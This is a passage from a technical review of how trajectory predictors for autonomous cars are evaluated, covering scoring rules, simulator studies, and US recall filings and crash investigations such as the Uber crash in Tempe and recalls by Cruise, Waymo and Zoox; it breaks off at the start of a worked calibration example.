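The error hardly changed, while the collision rate more than doubled in every row. Judged by minADE alone, the predictor would seem to handle risky scenes as well as ordinary ones. Neither metric measures calibration, however. The collision rate can rise because road users are closer together, and a forecast may correctly include a collision as an unlikely possibility.

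The rows also differ in when the danger score is available. A score based on past movement is available when the car makes its forecast, and the scenes it selected had slightly lower error than the rest. Scenes selected by recorded future movement, and so by outcome, had slightly higher error than the rest. The main version of the score uses both past and future movement, so a car could not apply it while driving.

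Stoler and colleagues also changed the training to discourage predicted collisions. MTR's collision rate in the riskiest scenes fell from 0.100 to 0.086, but its error rose from 0.74 to 0.89 metres.

In *CRITERIA*, Chen, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli (2023) averaged the minFDE of five predictors on each Argoverse scene and called the 10% of scenes with the highest averages "hard". In hard scenes with long turns, minFDE ranged from 4.3 to 7.4 metres, compared with 0.96 to 1.73 metres overall. This increase is weak evidence of how the predictors handle danger, because the scenes were chosen for their large errors.

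Their counts are more useful when sorted by road layout, which a car can largely get from its map. About 13% of the scenes near a turn were hard, compared with 4% of those on straight stretches. A car could therefore drive more cautiously near turns, before anything unusual happens.

*Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues, 2022) sorted Waymo recordings by type of movement and by how long the sensors had been tracking each road user. For pedestrians tracked for the full second before the forecast, the average error was between 0.34 and 0.51 metres, depending on the predictor. For those who had come into view only 0.1 seconds before the forecast, it was between 0.84 and 2.37 metres. This group might include a child who has just appeared from behind a parked car, and the planner has access to how long she has been tracked.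 The most complex of the three predictors did worst in this group, with more than twice the error of a constant-velocity forecast. Its training data included only the road users Waymo selected for its competition, which may explain much of the difference.

They also looked for pedestrians who stood still during the observed second and then started to move, but found none. They defined standing still as moving at no more than 1 centimetre per second, so small tracking errors may have ruled everyone out. The study therefore has no score for cases like the woman at the kerb.

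A predictor can also flag unusual scenes before the outcome is known. In *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trained several networks for the same task and treated disagreement between their predictions as a sign that a car's situation was rare in the training data. Calibration could be checked separately on the scenes flagged this way, although networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

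SafeShift, CRITERIA and the study of tracking time measured errors but did not check calibration. Cao and colleagues compared calibration across conditions known beforehand. By their measure, it was worse at high speeds and when the nearest road user was very close or very far away. But their forecasts were for vehicles, and the doubts about their measure apply here too. Safaei grouped pedestrians by their distance from the phone camera, but people close to it are not necessarily in danger.

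## Driving experiments: whether better scores mean safer driving

A predictor can score well on recordings and still make no difference to how safely a car drives. Most tests so far were open-loop, meaning researchers compared forecasts with a fixed recording and no vehicle acted on them. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner uses the forecasts to drive, nearly always in a simulator, and researchers measure how well the car drives. Most studies that compare the two find that displacement error on recordings is a poor guide to driving performance. They disagree about what would be a better guide, and few report safety separately from speed and comfort.

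### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose one predictor gives a high probability that a woman at the kerb will step out, so the car slows, she notices, and she crosses. In the same situation, another predictor gives a very low probability, so the car keeps its speed and she waits. Both forecasts look right afterwards because each affected the car's speed, which affected her decision.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting difference between recordings and real driving the dynamics gap. On the road, the forecast changes what the car does, which changes what people do. A recording contains only what followed from the recorded driver's choice. If that driver slowed and the woman crossed, the second forecast counts as an error, even though it would have come true for a car that relied on it.

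A car acts on its forecasts and so can change the outcome, whereas a forecast of rain has no effect on the rain. This also complicates calibration. If the car brakes whenever a collision seems likely, few of those collisions happen, and a reliability diagram based on its drives would make good warnings look like false alarms. To be checkable, the forecast has to give how likely the woman is to do something if the car takes a particular action.

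### Eight predictors in a simulator

Tran and colleagues chose ten predictors, but two, HOME and DSP, were too slow to drive with. The other eight ranged from a constant-velocity model, to methods that look up similar past movements, to neural networks that use a map. All were trained on about 60,000 scenes from SUMMIT, the simulator later used to test them, so differences between real and simulated traffic cannot explain the results.

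The researchers combined each predictor with two planners. The simpler one, RVO, treats the forecast paths as certain and picks a velocity that avoids them. The other, DESPOT, allows for uncertainty and for how other road users respond to the car. Both controlled only the car's speed along a 50-metre route among simulated vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. They ran each predictor in 50 such scenarios per experiment.

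Tran and colleagues measured safety by the share of time the car spent within one metre of anyone else, because DESPOT rarely caused collisions. They rescaled this share, the average speed and the jerkiness of the ride to run from 0 to 1, then averaged the three into one number for driving performance, so safety has only a third of the weight. The safety measure is also crude, since a pedestrian who squeezes past a stationary car counts the same as one whom the car narrowly misses at speed.

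The table shows how the predictors' errors correlated with driving performance. The coefficients are calculated from the changes in correlation that the paper lists. A coefficient of −1 means perfect agreement between low error and good driving.

| Error measure | RVO planner | DESPOT planner |
|---|---|---|
| ADE on recorded scenes | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| minADE on recorded scenes | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| ADE measured while driving | −0.77 | −0.51 |

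With the DESPOT planner, predictors with larger errors on recorded scenes tended to produce better driving. When the researchers measured errors during the drives instead, lower error was associated with better driving for both DESPOT and RVO. They conclude that the dynamics gap explains 77% of the mismatch between errors on recorded scenes and driving performance for RVO, and 70% for DESPOT.

Those percentages are less reliable than they appear. For RVO, switching from ADE to minADE on the recorded scenes removed 70% of the mismatch without any driving, so the contributions overlap. With eight predictors, a correlation of −0.51 could also easily be due to chance. To measure the error while driving, an engineer has to run the drives, which also provide the near misses.

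### The cost of slow forecasts

In those first experiments, the simulator waited for every forecast. Tran and colleagues then limited the time available to DESPOT, which needs many forecasts to plan each step. The table gives the driving performance with six of the predictors when the simulator ran in real time and when it allowed 10 or 30 times as long.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
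|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Social KNN | 0.248 s | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

In real time, the car drove best by a wide margin with the two simplest predictors. Extra time helped the slower predictors most, but even with 30 times as long, none of them outperformed constant acceleration. An accuracy benchmark with no time limit doesn't measure how much slow prediction worsens driving. The size of this effect depends on the hardware and the planner, and the RVO planner was unaffected because it needs only one forecast per step.

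### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Another way to make scores better reflect driving is to count an error more heavily if it would change what the car does. Suppose a pedestrian ends up half a metre inside the car's lane. One forecast puts her 1.5 metres inside it, and another puts her half a metre outside. Both have a displacement error of 1 metre. The car brakes, as it should, if it uses the first forecast, but keeps its speed and hits her if it uses the second. If an evaluator multiplied errors by 10 whenever they led to the wrong action, the first forecast would still score 1 metre and the second would score 10.

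Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, developed a version that doesn't depend on a particular planner. They started with a formula for the cost of a driving plan, which adds up terms such as distance from the lane centre, effort of control and closeness to other people. They set the weights of these terms so that the cheapest plan resembled what human drivers did in recordings. The sensitivity g is how fast this cost changes when a forecast position moves slightly. A high value means that the forecast matters to the plan. In their worked example, they multiply each displacement error by

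1 + max(0, g at the forecast − g at the true future).

In the example, another vehicle is approaching the car head-on. Two forecasts have the same displacement error, but one veers into the car's path and has a sensitivity of 0.90, while the other steers away and has a sensitivity of 0.21. The sensitivity for the true future is 0.57. The multipliers are therefore 1.33 and 1, so the first forecast scores 33% worse (the paper gives 25%).

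But the first forecast exaggerates the danger, and the second understates it. This formula adds no extra penalty when a forecast misses a collision. Using the absolute difference would penalise both errors, with multipliers of 1.33 for the exaggeration and 1.36 for the understatement.

Displacement error is improper, and such weighting doesn't fix that. The weighting can also make a proper score improper if the weight depends on the outcome. In the earlier example, a weight of 50 made 34% the best report when the probability was 1%.

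A weight that depends on the forecast causes a different problem, because a predictor can reduce its penalty by making the forecast seem unimportant. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the Brier score by 1 + q, where q is the reported probability that the pedestrian steps out, on the grounds that a higher probability affects the plan more. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

(1 + q) × [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

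For p = 0.3, the best report is 0.21. For small probabilities, the best report is about half the true probability. A true probability of 0.0015 would be reported as 0.00075, which is below the action threshold of 0.001 used earlier, so the car would no longer slow down. The weight in this example never exceeds 2.

Two kinds of weighting avoid the problem. An evaluator can fix the weights from what was known before the forecast, such as the car's speed and how close the person was, or score the decision itself by adding up the costs of braking and the losses from collisions, as relative economic value does for weather forecasts. If the planner follows the cost-loss rule, the honest probability gives the lowest expected total, so this second score is proper. It is not strictly proper, because any other probability on the same side of the threshold leads to the same action.

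Ivanovic and Pavone applied their sensitivities to recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore. The predictor Trajectron++ was most accurate for the vehicles that mattered most to the plan. Among pedestrians, it was least accurate for those of moderate importance. These results help diagnose the predictor, but no car drove using its forecasts, so they do not show that the weighted score tracks driving performance any better.

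### Spread in busy scenes, accuracy in quiet ones

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, did test a new score against driving. Their idea is that accuracy is enough on a quiet road, while at a busy junction the planner needs to know all the ways in which others might move. A small network estimates the probability P that a scene is critical from the recent movements of the car and its neighbours. The score is

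P × diversity − (1 − P) × ADE.

Diversity measures how widely the forecast paths spread. It is the area of an ellipse fitted around them, leaving out the constant π. If P is 0.9, the ADE is 1 metre and the diversity is 0.35, the score is 0.9 × 0.35 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.215. With the same P and ADE but a diversity of 0.06, the score is −0.046.

The researchers ran a planner with three different predictors through 9,059 scenes and compared each scene's score with how well the car drove in it. Their measure of driving again combined safety, comfort and efficiency. They negated ADE so that a positive correlation would always be desirable.

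| Predictor | Minus ADE, overall driving | Diversity alone, overall driving | New score, overall driving | New score, collision measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | −0.34 | −0.59 | +0.22 | −0.16 |
| AutoBot | −0.37 | +0.61 | +0.27 | −0.12 |
| Wayformer | −0.40 | −0.59 | +0.18 | −0.11 |

Only the new score's correlations had the right sign for all three predictors. But a correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation in driving, and one of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in collisions. The correlation for diversity alone ranges from −0.59 to +0.61 across predictors, so the combined score might behave differently with a fourth predictor.

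The ADE column shows that the car drove worse in scenes where the forecasts were more accurate. This is probably because people don't move far in slow, crowded traffic, so forecast errors are small, but the car also makes little progress. These correlations compare scenes using the same predictor, so they cannot show which predictor is better for a car.

The score also rewards spread without limit. When a scene is certainly critical, P is 1 and the score no longer depends on the recorded outcome, so a predictor that scattered its paths over the whole junction would score best. Da and colleagues suggest capping the diversity by how far a road user could physically travel, which would limit this reward but not remove it.

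### Recorded drives through Tartu

A test in Tartu, Estonia, came closer to the conditions inside a real car. In *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024) ran a complete set of driving software on a laptop, replaying four hours and 15 minutes of raw sensor data recorded by a Lexus driving around the city. The predictors received pedestrians' positions as the car's own detector and tracker estimated them, errors included, and had to finish each forecast within 0.4 seconds. Because the data was a recording, the pedestrians could not react to the planner, so the dynamics gap remained.

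The table gives the average displacement error over the next 4.8 seconds, counting the closest path where there were several.

| Predictor | One path | Five paths | Ten paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.61 m | – | – |
| PECNet | 1.75 m | 1.64 m | 1.56 m |
| SGNet | 1.85 m | 1.39 m | 1.30 m |
| GATraj | 1.87 m | 1.13 m | 0.92 m |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.59 m | 1.91 m | too slow |

No trained predictor limited to one path beat the assumption that people keep walking at the same velocity. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PECNet and SGNet, because they do not rank their paths and so their single path was a random draw. In the earlier bell curve example, a random draw from a perfectly correct forecast had an error 41% larger than the forecast's centre did. The errors of these two predictors were only 9% and 15% larger than the constant-velocity error. Random drawing cannot explain GATraj's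 result, because Zabolotnii and colleagues used its most likely path.

All four networks had been trained on other datasets, and many of the pedestrians in Tartu were standing still, which favours a constant-velocity forecast. The test is good evidence that results on clean benchmark data do not automatically hold for data from a car's own sensors. It does not measure whether any of the predictors would have made the car safer.

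### Perfect forecasts with two planners

To test how much a better predictor could help, *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) included an "oracle" that gives the planner the recorded future instead of a prediction. The paper compared the oracle with trained predictors, reduced versions of them, and simple kinematic rules in 50 scenes of merging, crossing and other interactions. One planner used only the most probable path for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepared for several paths and put off committing to one for as long as it could.

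| Predictor | minADE in the simulation | Collisions, single-path planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 6% |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% |
| AutoBot | 1.07 m | 14% | 8% |
| Kinematic rules | 1.52–2.93 m | 18% | 4% |

Even with perfect forecasts, the single-path planner collided in 6 of the 50 scenes. Across all eight predictors, it had 55 collisions in 400 runs, while the contingency planner had 19. Changing the planner therefore affected collisions far more than changing the predictor. One drawback was that the contingency planner drove about 1 metre per second slower on average.

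The differences between predictors are too small to interpret. One collision changes the collision rate by 2 percentage points, so MTR-Mini's apparent advantage over the full-sized MTR is one collision against four. On nuPlan's overall score, which also covers progress and comfort, the kinematic rules came last with the contingency planner, but with the other planner they tied for best among the non-oracle predictors. A planner that uses only one predicted path gains little from a good multimodal forecast.

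Bouzidi and colleagues also found that forecasts that jumped from one future to another between time steps seemed to harm the single-path planner, which kept changing its plan. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between consistent forecasts and driving performance. The newer study used recorded road users who did not react to the car, so it leaves out the dynamics gap that Tran and colleagues considered most important.

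### Evidence from larger models

The strongest evidence that open-loop scores can be informative comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models of the same design on up to 447,000 hours of driving, using a log score for each road user's next movement. As they used more computing power, this score improved on held-out data and the models failed fewer scenarios in simulation.

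The researchers had briefly retrained each model to output the car's own plan, so the models were not supplying forecasts to a separate planner. Crashes counted as failures, but so did making much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Displacement errors also improved with scale, so the study does not show that the log score is the better guide. A reasonable reading is that most scores improve together when a single design improves overall. The choice of score matters more when comparing different designs, where the link between scores and driving performance is weaker.

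*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used published results to compare driving systems of different designs on the paths they plan for themselves. Across seven systems, the rank correlation between displacement error and driving score in simulation was −0.36, which could well be chance (p = 0.43). A score based on whether the planned path avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress correlated much more strongly with driving score, at 0.90 across eight systems. But the correlation for its collision component alone was only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress.

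This partly reflects how the simulator calculates its driving score. In one version of the benchmark, hitting a pedestrian multiplies a route's score by 0.50, and each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.70. Two slow-driving penalties therefore lower the score about as much as hitting a pedestrian. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rank of SafeDrive, the system with the best collision score, to such penalties. But they also say that most of their comparison used another version of the benchmark, which reports slow driving separately.

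Some newer systems have no separate predictor to score. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained simple classifiers to read the expected positions of other vehicles from inside these systems' networks. In simulated drives that ended in a collision, the signal for the nearby vehicle became strong only in the last second. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres in that time, less than half the distance it needs to stop gently.

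However, these drives were selected by their outcome, which brings back the forecaster's dilemma. If a network registered a vehicle early and the car braked, the drive never entered the sample. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, Jeon and colleagues altered the network's internal estimate of where another vehicle would go. The planned path changed in 113 of 181 cases, so these networks' forecasts of other vehicles do affect driving. The researchers did not examine pedestrians.

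### Simulated people and rare collisions

Every simulator in which road users react contains a model of how people behave, which is itself a forecast. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated road users still differ from real ones, and some road users in Waymo's simulations are networks trained to imitate recorded behaviour. Suppose real pedestrians step out in front of the car once in 1,000 encounters, but simulated ones do so once in 10,000. A predictor whose probabilities are ten times too low would then look calibrated in the simulator, and the car would seem safe. Replaying recordings avoids this error, but the recorded people can't react to what the car does.

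Collisions are also too rare for small experiments to show which predictor leads to fewer of them. Researchers need about 1,100 scenes per predictor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between collision rates of 2% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of one and two in 10,000, they need about 235,000 scenes per predictor. Near misses are more common, but counting them helps only if the predictors that produce fewer near misses also produce fewer collisions.

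Finally, a cautious planner can hide a bad predictor. If the car stays 3 metres from every forecast position, a 2-metre error does no harm, and the only sign of it may be a slower trip. In Bouzidi and colleagues' study, when crude kinematic rules made the forecasts, switching to the contingency planner cut collisions from 18% to 4%. A fair comparison would therefore adjust the planner until the car is equally assertive with every predictor before counting collisions. Baniodeh and colleagues did something similar, tuning each model so that cases of driving much further than the human and cases of driving much less far were in about the same proportion. Without such an adjustment, a lower collision rate may only mean that the car drove more slowly.

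## What recalls and crash investigations show

Large fleets have collisions that are too rare to study in experiments, and the official documents that follow sometimes list a wrong forecast as a cause. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. In every recall described here that lists a wrong forecast as a cause, the company had updated the software before it filed the report.

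### Three ways for a forecast to fail

If the woman at the kerb steps out and the car hits her, the software may have failed to detect her or mistaken her for something else. It may have recognised her but not included stepping out among its predictions. Or it may have included it but assigned it too low a probability for the planner to brake.

A single crash can prove a forecast wrong if the forecast left out what the person did, but not if it gave that behaviour a low probability, because leaving a behaviour out amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

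### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a timeline of the software's forecasts that is more detailed than anything in the recall filings described here.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
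|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No forecast |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stays still or along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
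| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision path |

The software predicted each object's path from its past positions and any goal assigned to its type. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane were expected to follow the lane, while unknown objects had no goal and were expected to stay where they were. The software discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

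The sensors had detected her in time for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 74 metres away, travelling at 72 km/h, and a gentle stop from that speed takes about 67 metres. But the software misclassified her, and apparently as a result it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says the software generated several possible paths for each object. The published timeline does not list those paths or give their probabilities, so a crossing path cannot be completely ruled out.

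Pedestrians were rare on that road. A one-day count after the crash found 66, compared with a daily average of 16,800 northbound vehicles. A predictor could leave out people crossing there and its average error would barely change.

The forecast was only one of several causes. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if hard braking could prevent the collision. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking, and the human operator was looking down instead of at the road. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

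Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when reclassifying it, then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. According to Uber, this version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, forecast that she would cross and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result supports the diagnosis, but the new version contained other changes, and its developers knew about this crash. The replay is therefore weak evidence about how the software would respond to other people.

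### A bus that bends and a pickup towed at an angle

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from General Motors subsidiary Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the car detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

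This failure involved both perception and prediction. The car's sensors could not detect the front of the bus, but the rear section was in view, and the software seems to have given more weight to its estimate of the hidden part than to the movement of the visible part. Cruise does not say whether the software also accounted for the possibility that the bus might brake.

A software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, introduced the fault. Tests of the previous version's calibration could not have revealed it. The filing, which covers 300 vehicles, also lists a second affected release from four weeks later. If checking a rare forecast takes months of driving, an evaluator may have to pool results from several versions of the predictor, and one of them may have a fault that the others don't.

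On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the tow truck driving straight along a shared centre turn lane, with the pickup sticking out into the traffic lane to its right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that neither car was carrying riders, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor.

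The wheels at the back of the towed pickup were turned well to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck and did not follow directly behind it. Waymo concluded that this persistent misalignment had caused its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly.

Most vehicles move in roughly the direction they point, and most towed vehicles swing into line behind the vehicle towing them. A predictor that relied on either pattern could have predicted that the pickup would clear the lane. A forecast that the pickup would keep its current velocity would probably have been close to right. Neither of Waymo's documents gives the path that the software predicted. They describe no failure to detect the pickup, so the error appears to lie in the forecast, but they do not show whether the forecast omitted the pickup's actual path or gave it a low probability.

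The second collision adds little evidence about how often such errors occur, because it was not independent of the first. Both cars were in the same fleet and met the same pickup, so if one mispredicted the pickup's movement, the other was likely to as well.

Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA on 15 December, began updating its cars on 20 December and finished on 12 January 2024. In February it filed the recall, which covered 444 vehicles. The company calls such a configuration of vehicles "exceptionally rare" but gives no figure, and it reported nothing in the field for the defect's cause. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), a letter acknowledging the recall, asked Waymo to add details of the recalled component and explain how it had identified the affected vehicles, but did not ask what the software had forecast.

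### An "inaccurately confident" forecast

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, describes a situation in which a car creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph (64 km/h), the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. It could then plan its path based on that forecast and be unable to react in time when the car stopped.

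This is the closest any of these filings comes to describing a calibration failure. The robotaxi had detected the car but gave little or no probability to it stopping. One crash cannot show that this confidence was wrong, however. If 95% of cars that creep out like this do pull into the lane, a forecast of 95% was correct, and the fault was in the planner, which did not allow for the other 5%. If half of them stop, the same forecast was badly overconfident. Zoox does not publish the confidence or say how often such cars stop.

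The robotaxi had overestimated the chance that another vehicle would get in its way. Overestimating a danger is therefore not always safer, because a robotaxi that chooses a path to avoid a car it expects to pull out may hit that car if it stops instead.

Cruise's software may have made a reasonable forecast before an earlier crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) describes a driverless car turning left across oncoming traffic on 3 June 2022. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph, above the 25 mph limit, in a lane for buses and right turns. The software predicted that it would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard partway through its turn. The other car went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

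Cruise writes that the software had to choose between two risks and chose the one less likely to cause a serious collision. This suggests, without proving it, that the software had considered both futures. Suppose that a front-end collision would have been ten times as bad as the one that happened, and let p be the probability that the other car turns right. Stopping risks the lesser collision if the car goes straight, and continuing risks the worse one if it turns. Stopping is better when

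10p > 1 − p,

or p greater than about 9%. With these figures, even a forecast that the car would probably go straight could justify stopping. The filing nevertheless says that the software may not have correctly predicted the other car's sudden change of path, and that an updated version would have avoided the collision.

Cruise also reports how many driverless left turns of this kind its cars had made, while the other filings that attribute a crash to a forecast give no comparable figure. This was the only such crash in more than 123,560 turns. With only one crash, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 4.9 million turns to one in 22,000. Even a precise crash rate would not show how often the forecasts were wrong, because most wrong forecasts on such turns probably do not lead to a collision.

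### Braking for dangers that never came

When an autonomous car brakes unnecessarily, there is usually no public record of it unless someone runs into the car. In April 2024, motorcyclists ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles within four days. Zoox said that one vehicle had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and that the other had "incorrectly anticipated a collision" with the motorcycle that then hit it, which was weaving through traffic and crossing behind the vehicle.

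NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that Zoox vehicles contributed to four rear-end collisions, three of which caused injuries. One of the four did not meet the criteria for a crash report, so NHTSA learned of it from data it had requested from the company. Zoox recalled the software in March 2025, although it had argued that neither issue was a safety defect.

A similar investigation of Cruise gives an idea of how many events the public never hears about. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports that the agency analysed 7,632 occasions on which Cruise's software had braked hard and found that the vehicles had contributed to ten reported crashes, about one for every 760 events. The total includes every stop above certain thresholds, necessary or not, so it is not a count of false alarms.

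After this investigation, Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists three possible causes of unexpected braking: a wrong forecast of a road user close behind, less precise sensor readings at close range, and a mistaken reaction to something ahead. Cruise does not say how often each cause was responsible. Sorting the events by cause would be hard even with full records, because braking can itself prevent the predicted collision (the dynamics gap).

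### The recalls of 2026

Several recalls in 2026 involved driving software, but the published accounts do not give a wrong forecast of another road user as the cause. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow but not stop for flooded lanes, and Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns a failure to detect heavy smoke. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

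Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) is a borderline case. It covers 223 test vehicles that could move into an adjacent lane without leaving enough room for the vehicle already there. Avride writes that the software could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", but this confidence concerns the car's own manoeuvre, and the filing does not mention a wrong forecast of the other driver's behaviour.

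NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), which opened the investigation behind this recall, cites 16 crashes. Videos show Avride cars changing lanes into nearby vehicles and failing to slow for others entering their lane. A bad forecast could cause this, but so could a failure to detect the other vehicle or a planner that accepts gaps that are too small. The videos don't show which of these was the cause.

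### Why crash records cannot measure calibration

Crash investigations can show that a failure exists and sometimes how it happened. Uber's discarded tracking history and Cruise's assumption about the hidden half of a bus are specific faults that could easily have gone unnoticed in an average score. But these cases came to light because they ended in crashes, so judging forecasts by them alone would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

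Suppose a car keeps its speed in a million encounters, each with one pedestrian, and ten of the pedestrians step out. One predictor had given each pedestrian a one in 100,000 probability of stepping out, and another had given each a probability of one in a million. The first predictor's probabilities add up to ten, the number who stepped out, while the second's add up to one. Even if investigators obtained the forecasts for those ten people, both predictors would seem to have been badly wrong. Investigators would need to add up the probabilities from all the encounters, including the 999,990 in which the pedestrian did not step out, to tell that the first predictor was calibrated on average and the second was not.

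### What US companies have to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. They have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle needs towing. Federal crash-reporting rules do not require companies to report uneventful encounters.

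Companies report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They have to report crashes with less damage only in some circumstances, such as when the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or hit something else. Before the 2025 change, they had to report every crash involving an automated driving system. A collision between other road users can also be reportable if the automated vehicle's braking contributed to it, even if nothing touched that vehicle. Near misses do not have to be reported, even when the software's prediction was badly wrong.

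NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), part of a request to collect these reports for another three years, lists the information that companies must update when they learn something new. The list includes injury severity, the vehicle's movement before the crash, the availability of data and a written narrative. It does not include a record of the software's forecasts. A company could describe a forecast in the narrative, but it may ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential.

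NHTSA warns that totals in some of its charts of these reports can exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may have reported the same crash. The 2025 rules reduce this duplication by generally requiring only one company to report each crash.

NHTSA could request more information from companies, including the probabilities behind a car's decisions, even those made when it did not brake. The law allows the agency to require companies to answer specific questions, and the general order states that it may also investigate incidents that did not end in a crash. It made a similar request in the Cruise investigation and obtained records of thousands of hard stops, nearly all of which had caused no reported crash.

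## A weather-style check of a safety forecast, worked through

A fleet operator could check its cars' forecasts of pedestrian behaviour much as a weather service checks its forecasts of rain. The example below does this for one event and 100,000 forecasts. All the numbers are invented.

### Reading one probability off six paths

The evaluator first defines the event as a pedestrian entering the car's planned path within three seconds of the forecast. The planned path is the strip of road the car would cover if it followed the plan it had at the time of the forecast. The evaluator also decides in advance which cases count, for example one forecast for every pedestrian who comes within 40 metres of the car. Choosing the cases afterwards, such as those in which the car braked hard, would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

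Suppose the predictor outputs these six paths for the woman at the kerb.

| Path | Confidence | Enters the planned path |
|---|---|---|
| Waits at the kerb | 0.62 | Never |
| Walks along the pavement | 0.25 | Never |
| Turns back | 0.08 | Never |
| Steps straight out | 0.03 | After 1.8 s |
| Crosses at an angle | 0.015 | After 2.7 s |
| Waits, then crosses | 0.005 | After 4.1 s |

The probability of the event is 0.03 + 0.015 = 0.045. The last path doesn't count because it enters too late. If the confidences did not sum to 1, the evaluator would first divide each by their total.

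If a predictor outputs a separate density for each moment, the chance that she enters the planned path at some point is ambiguous. With 1% of the probability inside the path at each of 30 moments, that chance could be as low as 1%, if the same futures are inside every time, or as high as 30%, if different ones are. Sampling complete futures avoids this ambiguity, but small probabilities require many samples. With 20,000 samples, an event with a probability of 0.0005 turns up about ten times, give or take three.

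### 100,000 forecasts in four groups

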